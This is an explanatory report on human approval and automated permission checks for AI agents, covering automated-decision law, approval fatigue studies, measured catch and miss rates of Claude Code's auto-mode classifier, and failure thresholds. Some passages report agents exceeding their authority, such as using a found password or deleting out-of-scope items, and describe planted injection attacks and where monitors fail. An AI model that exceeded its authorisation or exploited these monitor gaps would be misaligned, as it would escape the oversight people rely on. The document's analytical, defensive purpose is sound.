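The retailer's list of tiers omits refusing a refund, which Article 22 may cover. The retailer graded refunds by what it could lose, and a refusal costs it nothing at the time. The customer loses instead, and may have a legal right to the money. It is arguable whether refusing $80 for a kettle affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Closing a customer's account for suspected fraud is a much clearer case, particularly if the account holds store credit. The retailer could sensibly let the agent refuse small claims if customers can easily get an employee to review the decision,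 and require an employee's approval before the agent closes any account.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless the decision relies on sensitive data. The company must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A British lender can therefore let an agent refuse loans routinely, so long as a person will reconsider a refusal on request, whereas a lender in the EU would first have to show that an exception applied.

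### Reserving a decision for a person, or licensing a machine

Some laws require a person to make a particular decision, however good the software is. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may decide whether treatment is medically necessary, after considering the patient's clinical history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Texas and Arizona passed related laws in 2025. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people, also require an appropriate health professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

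These laws focus on refusals because wrongly denying treatment can cause a patient lasting harm, while wrongly approving it mostly costs the insurer money. Deployers can make the same distinction, since an agent may be fit to approve requests alone long before it is fit to refuse them.

By contrast, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive without human supervision if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. The act defines autonomous travel as driving in which the vehicle's equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

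The act makes an "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. This is usually the manufacturer or software developer, and it must be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its obligations. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle signals that person to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period. The safety principles under the act must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can investigate failures, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

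Neither approach is easy to apply to a general-purpose agent. SB 1120 works because "medical necessity" was already a distinct decision made by a licensed profession. The vehicles act works because driving is one activity, with known hazards and extensive evidence on how well people do it. Nothing comparable exists for an assistant that might both book a gym class and negotiate a lease. A regulator could more plausibly license narrow uses, such as payments below a limit, than agents in general.

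US law has long allowed software to act alone in ordinary commerce. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed them. The drafters had much simpler software in mind, but the wording isn't limited to such software. An American retailer's agent therefore needs no special permission to agree to a refund.

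### The rest of US law

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on when an AI agent needs human approval. Older federal laws apply to what the agent does, as they would if an employee did it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, requires a lender to give a rejected applicant specific reasons. It doesn't forbid a machine from making the decision, but a lender that cannot explain its agent's refusals will struggle to comply.

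The states have gone further, though not consistently. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, with compliance due from January 2027. Covered businesses must give notice and generally let people opt out. One way to avoid offering the opt-out is to let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Many approval steps would not meet the rules' definition of human involvement, which requires a person to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

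In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed a broad law providing for appeals with human review where technically feasible, then in 2025 delayed its start. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one makes some of these laws less certain to last. A company operating nationally may find it simplest to offer human review of significant refusals everywhere, since these state rules have that in common.

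### Does a required human make any difference?

Legally requiring human oversight doesn't guarantee that it will be effective. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one critic complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. Ben Green surveyed 41 human oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame.

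In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, licensed professionals made all of those decisions without enough time to read most of the patients' files. SB 1120 would require the doctor to consider the patient's history, but a regulator would still have to check whether the doctor had done so.

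Defenders of the requirement can reply that it gives the person affected legal grounds to contest the decision, and someone who must answer for it, even when the reviewer is careless. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber maintained that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22. If the law had simply allowed software to close accounts, the drivers could not have challenged the closures on the ground that the human review was nominal.

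This reply is convincing about rights that people use after a decision, but weaker about approval beforehand. A customer who appeals can provide information that an approving clerk may lack, such as an explanation of how the photograph shows the broken kettle. The "somebody who has to answer" may also be the wrong person, if a junior employee with a quota of several hundred approvals an hour takes the blame for a system that managers chose. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring that human overseers have authority and support, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet.

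The right to contest a decision also has limits, because people have to know about the decision and have time to fight it, and many will not bother over $80. The stranger who lost a gym place to Andrew's agent probably had no claim under Article 22, because the loss was too small. An appeal also cannot restore a deleted database. For small, reversible decisions, the British approach of letting the machine decide and guaranteeing a proper review seems better than compulsory sign-off, which would add cost and perhaps catch little. Where the harm is severe and permanent, a right to complain afterwards is no substitute for prevention, and a legal requirement for approval helps only if the approver can recognise a wrong action and has time to stop it.

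## What human approval and automated checks catch

An approval step prevents only the wrong actions that the approver notices and refuses. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that a human reviewer or automated check stops. If the retailer's agent proposes 100 wrong account changes and employees refuse 60 of them, their catch rate is 60%, and the other 40 changes go through. A deployer needs to know this rate to compare supervision with letting the agent act alone. The deployer also needs to know the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops, because an employee who refused everything would catch every wrong action but also block every harmless one.

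### Why approvers miss errors

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Automation bias can affect a reviewer even on the first request of the day. Asking people less often should reduce fatigue but may do little to reduce automation bias.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, the agent acted without an approval prompt, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver,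 so a deployer shouldn't take a high approval rate as proof that its staff trust the agent.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who had not. This was perhaps because they used agents more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The findings are self-reported and come from a sample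 that does not represent all developers.

Experiments show that reviewers can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but when faulty code passed the available tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. A clearer display may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

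The problem extends beyond programmers. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, summarised an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow the advice when the system was designed to be fair as when it was not, so giving them the final decision did not filter out the discrimination.

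### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the catch rates of people and an automated check on the same commands. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, an AI model reviews them instead and blocks those it judges dangerous.

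A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check stopped 937, or 89%.

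The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Adding the testers to the check would have raised its catch rate by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%, or 943 commands. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers should have caught around 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They caught six, which suggests that people and software tended to miss the same commands. A deployer that uses two reviewers therefore can't calculate their combined miss rate by multiplying their individual rates.

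Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check stopped a steady share throughout. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

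The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to human approval in general. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so a developer guarding a real project might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made their job easier. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it wanted customers to adopt, and clearly dangerous commands are the kind an automated check is best suited to recognise. Someone approving refunds at the retailer has a different task, judging a photograph and a price rather than a line of code. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the automated check probably still does better on obvious dangers, but the size of the gap in other cases is uncertain.

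Anthropic's usage data also suggest inattention. Users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because most prompts are for harmless commands that deserve approval. The rejection rate shows that the same users push back when they have something substantial to judge. But it doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans, since a user may reject a safe plan for being too complicated.

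The company then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which are likely to be much worse than ordinary ones.

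Anthropic also commissioned tests against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 scenarios in which outside content contained hostile instructions, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The check accounts for little of the second result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with no check.

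Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it is now the default on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The advice is sensible, but the study gives no evidence about how well people review such changes.

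### What the check missed in real work

The August commands were planted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, has the best figures on dangerous actions that an agent attempted unprompted. The company collected 52 cases in which Claude, while trying to help an employee, did more than the employee wanted, such as using a password it happened to find. The check missed 17% of them. It also blocked about 40 (0.4%) of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

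With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a check to recognise.

The check starts with a quick filter that makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. It removes most false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through.

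| Stage | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would stop about nine of them and roughly 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so five of every six blocks would still be false alarms. A false alarm does little to disrupt a coding agent because the agent usually finds another way to do the work, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A deployer can balance misses against false alarms differently for each tier. The retailer might use the lenient setting for capped refunds, where a miss costs at most $100, and a stricter one for account changes, with an employee reviewing everything the check blocks.

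In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which Anthropic withholds so that a persuasive one can't lead to a bad decision. The company said in March that auto mode was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who actually examined every action.

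### Why an independent test reported an 81% miss rate

A month later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reported a far worse result for the same product. They wrote 128 requests for routine technical chores, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files, and deliberately left the limits of each request vague. In one, they told the agent only that a stale job "could use attention". An answer key for each request listed the items the agent was allowed to change. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 were to items not on the list. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes, or 20%.

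Coverage explains some of the difference. The product allows some kinds of action without sending them to the check, and 93 of the 253 actions were of these kinds. Among the 160 actions the check did review, it missed 70% of the forbidden ones. Coverage therefore accounts for only about 11 percentage points of the 81%, but it matters to any deployer because a check cannot catch actions it never reviews.

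Most of the remaining difference comes from the kind of error each study tested. The August study tested whether a reviewer could recognise a plainly dangerous command, while Ji and colleagues tested whether the check could tell that a routine-looking command was aimed at the wrong item. For example, a command that deletes a user's own old file may look much the same as one that deletes a colleague's, which would be a serious mistake. Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they built a stress test and did not sample ordinary work. They ran each request once, on one model, and used another AI model to grade the actions. A human grader agreed with that model on 44 of 50.

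*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation of why the checks did so badly. In November the researchers repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three coding agents. The checks missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions, and the number missed varied between 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Under the answer key, for instance, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the check.

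The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again. The miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checks blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents redid all the tasks with the rules stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action. Lee and colleagues likewise found that agents break far fewer rules when the user states them in the task. Using a more powerful model as the checker did not reliably help. With one stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24, but only because the model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

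The high miss rates thus partly reflect incomplete instructions. They are still fair, because people often give incomplete instructions. A customer might ask the retailer's agent to "remove the old addresses" from an account, and the agent might delete one that another member of the household still uses. No check could detect this mistake without a rule such as "confirm each address with the customer before deleting it". The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant and might catch a mistake that software can't, but neither team tested people on these tasks, so there is no evidence on how often they would.

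Even with complete rules, Codex's check approved 16 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, mostly because it classed the possible damage as limited or reversible. Yang and colleagues took the rules they added from the answer key, but a deployer has to write its own and will probably leave something out.

### From catch rates to remaining errors

The number of dangerous actions that get past review depends on both the catch rate and how common those actions are. If 10 in every 10,000 sessions contain a dangerous action, reviewers who catch 13.6% of them miss about 8.6, and a check that catches 89% misses about 1.1. The same calculation gives widely varying numbers for the other results.

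| Reviewer and test | Share missed | Dangerous actions that go ahead, per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 10 |
| Testers, August study | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 9.5 |
| Automated check, August study | 11% | 1.1 |
| Automated check, 52 real cases | 17% | 1.7 |
| Automated check, ambiguous requests | 81% | 8.1 |

The check lets through about an eighth as many dangerous actions as the testers did when the danger is clear, but with ambiguous requests it does little better than the testers did with obvious ones. The last row probably understates the problem, because it is based on dangerous actions being as rare as before, while more than half of the attempted actions in the test by Ji and colleagues were out of bounds. Vague instructions produce more mistakes and make them harder to catch, so a deployer that writes clearer rules improves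 both the error rate and the share of errors caught.

The starting rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and a deployer should replace it with a measured rate. The catch rate should also come from similar work. None of these figures measures how many mistaken refunds a shop's employees or software would stop.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

Ben Green warns that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. This applies to companies as well as governments, because managers who promise human review may no longer have to defend the system on its merits. Telling a board that an employee approves every account change sounds reassuring, even if that employee catches only one wrong change in seven.

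Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews both claims. He does not conclude that people should leave the process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that testing cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that checking only the finished result misses some errors, so someone or something has to watch while the agent works.

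The usual reply to Green is that approval fails when people have to approve everything, and that fewer, better-placed approvals would work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that human involvement is often most valuable at important decisions and when something unusual happens, though it concedes that existing examples don't show where to draw the line. Developers seem to want this arrangement. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Those who habitually inspected an agent's exact code changes were also less likely to let destructive commands through. Human oversight has worked in some settings. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite UK child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, although the same researchers found that people didn't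 learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked.

The reply is plausible but only partly supported, because none of this research measured whether cutting the number of approvals raises the catch rate. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, before much fatigue could set in, so fewer prompts alone would not have been enough. Approvers also need time, a clear rule to apply, and information that doesn't come from the agent. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with these changes, since a deployer that keeps only a few approvals can still be required to prove that they work.

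For the retailer, this means taking employees off routine refunds, where an automated check and the $100 cap can provide most of the protection, and giving them more time for account changes. The approval screen should show the old and new details side by side, along with the customer's original message and how the customer proved their identity. For a change of email address, the employee could call the phone number already on file to get evidence that did not come from the agent.

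The retailer can then measure the result much as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a wrong account change among the real ones and blocking it from taking effect. If employees stop 45 of 50 planted changes, the approval step works, at least for errors like those. If they stop seven, which is roughly the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the retailer should redesign the step before relying on it to decide how many errors are acceptable.

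## Setting the acceptable failure rate for each tier

The EU's AI Act sets no maximum failure rate for general-purpose agents, and neither does the Singaporean or Australian guidance. A deployer therefore has to choose, for each tier, the highest failure rate at which the agent may act unsupervised. It can adopt an absolute limit, as aviation does, or require the agent to do at least as well as a competent person. It can also allow unsupervised action when the agent's mistakes would cost less than reviewing every action. These methods can give very different answers for the same action, and most deployers will need more than one.

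### What the AI Act requires instead of a number

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify risks, reduce them, and keep reviewing them while the system is in use. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not define acceptable risk or specify who decides. In practice, the provider decides first, and a regulator may later disagree.

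The article does require providers to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider of a hiring agent therefore can't measure an error rate of 4% and only then decide that 4% is acceptable. But it could set a lenient limit of 10% beforehand, and the article gives no basis for judging whether that is too high.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page is just as open about accuracy. It requires an "appropriate" level, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, this level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The state of the art is a weak guide for agents, because the best agent available may still make too many mistakes to work alone. The declared figure is more useful if the provider measured errors on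 similar actions, because a deployer can then compare it with its own threshold.

Before the act passed, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's original requirement that "any" remaining risk be acceptable was unworkable. It supported amendments that would have let providers consider what was reasonable and weigh costs against benefits. The final text refers to "relevant" remaining risk, but has no explicit cost-benefit test and still requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

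Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gap. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider how autonomously a system behaves. That draft and the draft on accuracy were still unfinished in October 2026. The retailer's refund agent is not high-risk, so neither article will apply to it even after December 2027. The retailer should still write down its thresholds before it sees any test results.

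### Absolute limits in aviation and industry

Aviation has the best-known numerical limits. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, matches the severity of a failure to how often it may happen. These limits are order-of-magnitude probabilities, averaged over flight hours.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
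|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or possible injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. British regulators worked it out for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The limit therefore rests on rough estimates and a convenient assumption, but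 the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

An aircraft manufacturer must do more than meet the numerical limit on failures. In general, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the manufacturer must check that failures it treats as independent really are. It may assume the crew will save the aircraft only if doing so takes no exceptional skill and the assumption fits service experience and acceptable studies of human performance. Under the same rule, a deployer could not rely on human approvers to catch an AI agent's errors until it had measured how many they catch.

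The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as a device that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard sorts these systems into four safety integrity levels (IEC, 1997), which are still in use.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if demands are rare | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, if demands are frequent or constant |
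|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts demands as rare if they come no more than once a year. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) misstates level 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000. That figure is the lowest failure probability in the level 4 band, and the standard doesn't let any single system claim a lower one. The IEC considered it the limit of what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, could achieve at the time.

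An agent's automated check, like the reactor's shutdown device, has to act when something goes wrong. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the planted dangerous commands and 17% of the real ones, so on either figure it would fall just short of level 1, which allows at most 10%. The comparison is loose because the check, unlike the shutdown device, receives requests constantly. Under the standard, engineers can predict failure rates only for hardware and must use judgement for design mistakes. A language model's errors are mostly design mistakes, because they come from how it interprets a request and not from a worn-out part. *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, by the equipment maker Omron, explains that the standard also doesn't specify which level a particular application needs.

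HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets limits on each person's yearly risk of death. For workers, a risk above 1 in 1,000 is normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits of the activity. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either group. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk if the organisation responsible keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. At major industrial sites, the yearly risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people should also be no higher than 1 in 5,000.

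HSE calls these figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and says they rarely make a difference because most industries do much better. Construction workers, for instance, had a death rate of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000. In June 2025, HSE was preparing to republish the framework without changing its principles.

These numbers concern deaths and injuries, so a deployer can't simply copy them for refunds or account changes, but it can use the way HSE combines them. HSE sets a ceiling on risk that no benefit normally justifies exceeding, and weighs costs against benefits only below it. It also expects organisations to keep reducing a risk below the ceiling if they can do so at reasonable cost. An agent that meets its threshold therefore still needs inexpensive safeguards, such as a payment tool that refunds only the original card.

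### Doing at least as well as a competent person

Basing the acceptable failure rate on human performance avoids choosing an arbitrary number. Britain's benchmark for self-driving vehicles is a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has some of the best data for such a comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. It reports 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is strong evidence that the taxis do better than the average driver there, but it is the company's own research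 and doesn't directly compare them with careful drivers. It also can't show how they compare on deaths alone, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles and might well have covered Waymo's distance without killing anyone.

No comparable data exist for the work most agents do, so their deployers have to collect their own. An early example is the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics and compared its results with those of a specialist centre that had more detailed images. They had decided in advance that the system must detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and US regulators authorised it to give results without a doctor interpreting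 the images.

The retailer also needs separate limits for refunds wrongly paid and wrongly refused, because an agent could avoid every wrongful payment by refusing all claims. To find out how well people do, the retailer could give the same past requests to several trained employees and to the agent. A senior employee could then grade the decisions without knowing who made them. If this test showed that careful employees get 1 in 1,000 account changes wrong, that rate would be a reasonable initial ceiling for the agent.

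The human standard stops a deployer from demanding perfection of software while tolerating much worse from its staff. If the agent makes half as many mistakes as employees, customers suffer more errors each week the retailer waits for a better agent. But matching employees who are rushed or badly trained proves very little. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, a rate too low to adopt as a target.

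Equal failure rates can also hide differences in severity, because an employee who mistypes an address and an agent that deletes the account have each made one error. Even if the mistakes are identical, the agent could do more harm in total if it is so cheap that the retailer starts automating changes it used to discourage, since more changes at the same failure rate mean more mistakes. Comparing the agent with employees works best when the deployer does it separately for each level of severity and also checks the total harm.

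Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with autonomy. They reason that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures could be good enough for an assistant but not for an agent that works alone, because the assistant's user can correct its mistakes before they take effect. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the combined reliability of an assistant and its user depends on how many mistakes the user actually catches.

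### The break-even failure rate

The expected-cost method uses the catch rate directly. Let p be the agent's failure rate, L the loss from one wrong action, r the cost of having an employee review one action, and c the employee's catch rate.

If nobody reviews the agent's actions, the expected loss is pL per action. If an employee reviews them, the retailer pays r each time and still suffers the share of errors that the employee misses, which is 1 − c. The expected cost with review is therefore r + (1 − c)pL. Acting unsupervised is cheaper when

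pL < r + (1 − c)pL

Subtracting (1 − c)pL from both sides leaves cpL < r. The left side is the loss that review prevents and the right side is what review costs. Dividing by cL gives the break-even rate:

p < r/(cL)

Suppose an employee takes two minutes to review an action, at a cost of $2, and catches half of the errors. For refunds, the limit is 2/(0.5 × 80), or 5%. The same calculation gives much lower limits for the retailer's other actions.

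| Action | Loss from one error | Break-even rate if employees catch 50% | Break-even rate if employees catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $80 | 5% | 18% |
| Account change | $4,000 | 0.1% | 0.37% |
| Bulk deletion | $4 million | 1 in 1 million | 3.7 in 1 million |

At a 5% failure rate, the agent pays 500 wrong refunds a week out of 10,000, which costs the retailer $40,000. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $20,000 and prevent half of that loss, so the retailer would break even. Below 5%, it saves money by not reviewing refunds.

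The formula leaves out the cost of blocking legitimate actions. If an employee refuses 5% of valid refunds, and each refusal costs $10 to sort out, review costs about 50 cents more per request and the break-even rate rises to about 6.3%. The formula also assumes that catching an error costs nothing further and that the errors employees catch are as expensive as those they miss. If they mostly catch the expensive ones, review is worth more than the formula implies and the limit should be lower.

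Despite these simplifications, the method has an advantage over picking a round number because the deployer must estimate what a mistake costs and how effective its reviewers are. Courts sometimes make a similar comparison when deciding whether someone was negligent. The method also shows why a single failure rate for the whole agent is of little use. A rate of 1% would be comfortably low for refunds but ten times too high for account changes.

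### Why a worse reviewer raises the limit

The last column of the table shows a serious flaw in the formula, which allows the agent more mistakes when employees catch fewer of them. When employees catch only 13.6% of wrong account changes, the agent may make almost four times as many mistakes before review becomes worthwhile. If they caught none, the formula would allow any failure rate. A useless review is indeed not worth paying for, but that doesn't make the agent safer, and customers would be right to object if a retailer cited its own staff's carelessness as a reason to let the agent make more mistakes.

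The formula compares only two options, but the retailer may have more. Suppose the agent gets 0.3% of account changes wrong, while an employee working without the agent gets 0.1% wrong and takes five minutes per change, which costs $5. The retailer then has at least four options.

| How the retailer handles an account change | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | $12.00 |
| Agent acts after a review that catches 13.6% of errors | $12.37 |
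| Agent acts after a review that catches 50% of errors | $8.00 |
| Employee makes the change | $9.00 |

If the retailer looked only at the first two rows, it would let the agent act alone and save 37 cents. It would do much better to improve the review or give the work back to employees. A deployer should therefore try to fix its approval step before using the formula, and should include the option of not using the agent for that action.

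The formula also gives managers a bad incentive. A team that wants to remove approvals has no reason to train its reviewers, since poor reviewing strengthens its case. An absolute ceiling on the failure rate removes this incentive. The threshold is then the lower of the break-even rate and the ceiling. If the retailer sets its ceiling for account changes at 0.1%, the rate its careful employees achieve, bad reviewers can't raise the threshold above that.

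### Clustered errors and rare disasters

Both the break-even rate and the human comparison use averages, which don't show when errors happen. An agent with a 1% failure rate might pay 100 wrong refunds every week, costing the retailer $8,000 a week. Another agent with the same average might pay none for 49 weeks, then misread a change in the returns policy and pay 5,000 invalid claims in the fiftieth, costing $400,000. The retailer can budget for the first pattern but might not notice the second until the money has gone. Its hourly limit of $10,000 would not help, because refunds would normally total less than that each hour even if the agent approved every request. The retailer would also need a limit on the share of requests that the agent approves.

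Agents that use the same model may all make the same mistake, even at different companies, whereas an employee's misreading usually stays with that employee. A failure threshold set for a single deployer doesn't limit the total damage if hundreds of deployers have the same fault in the same week.

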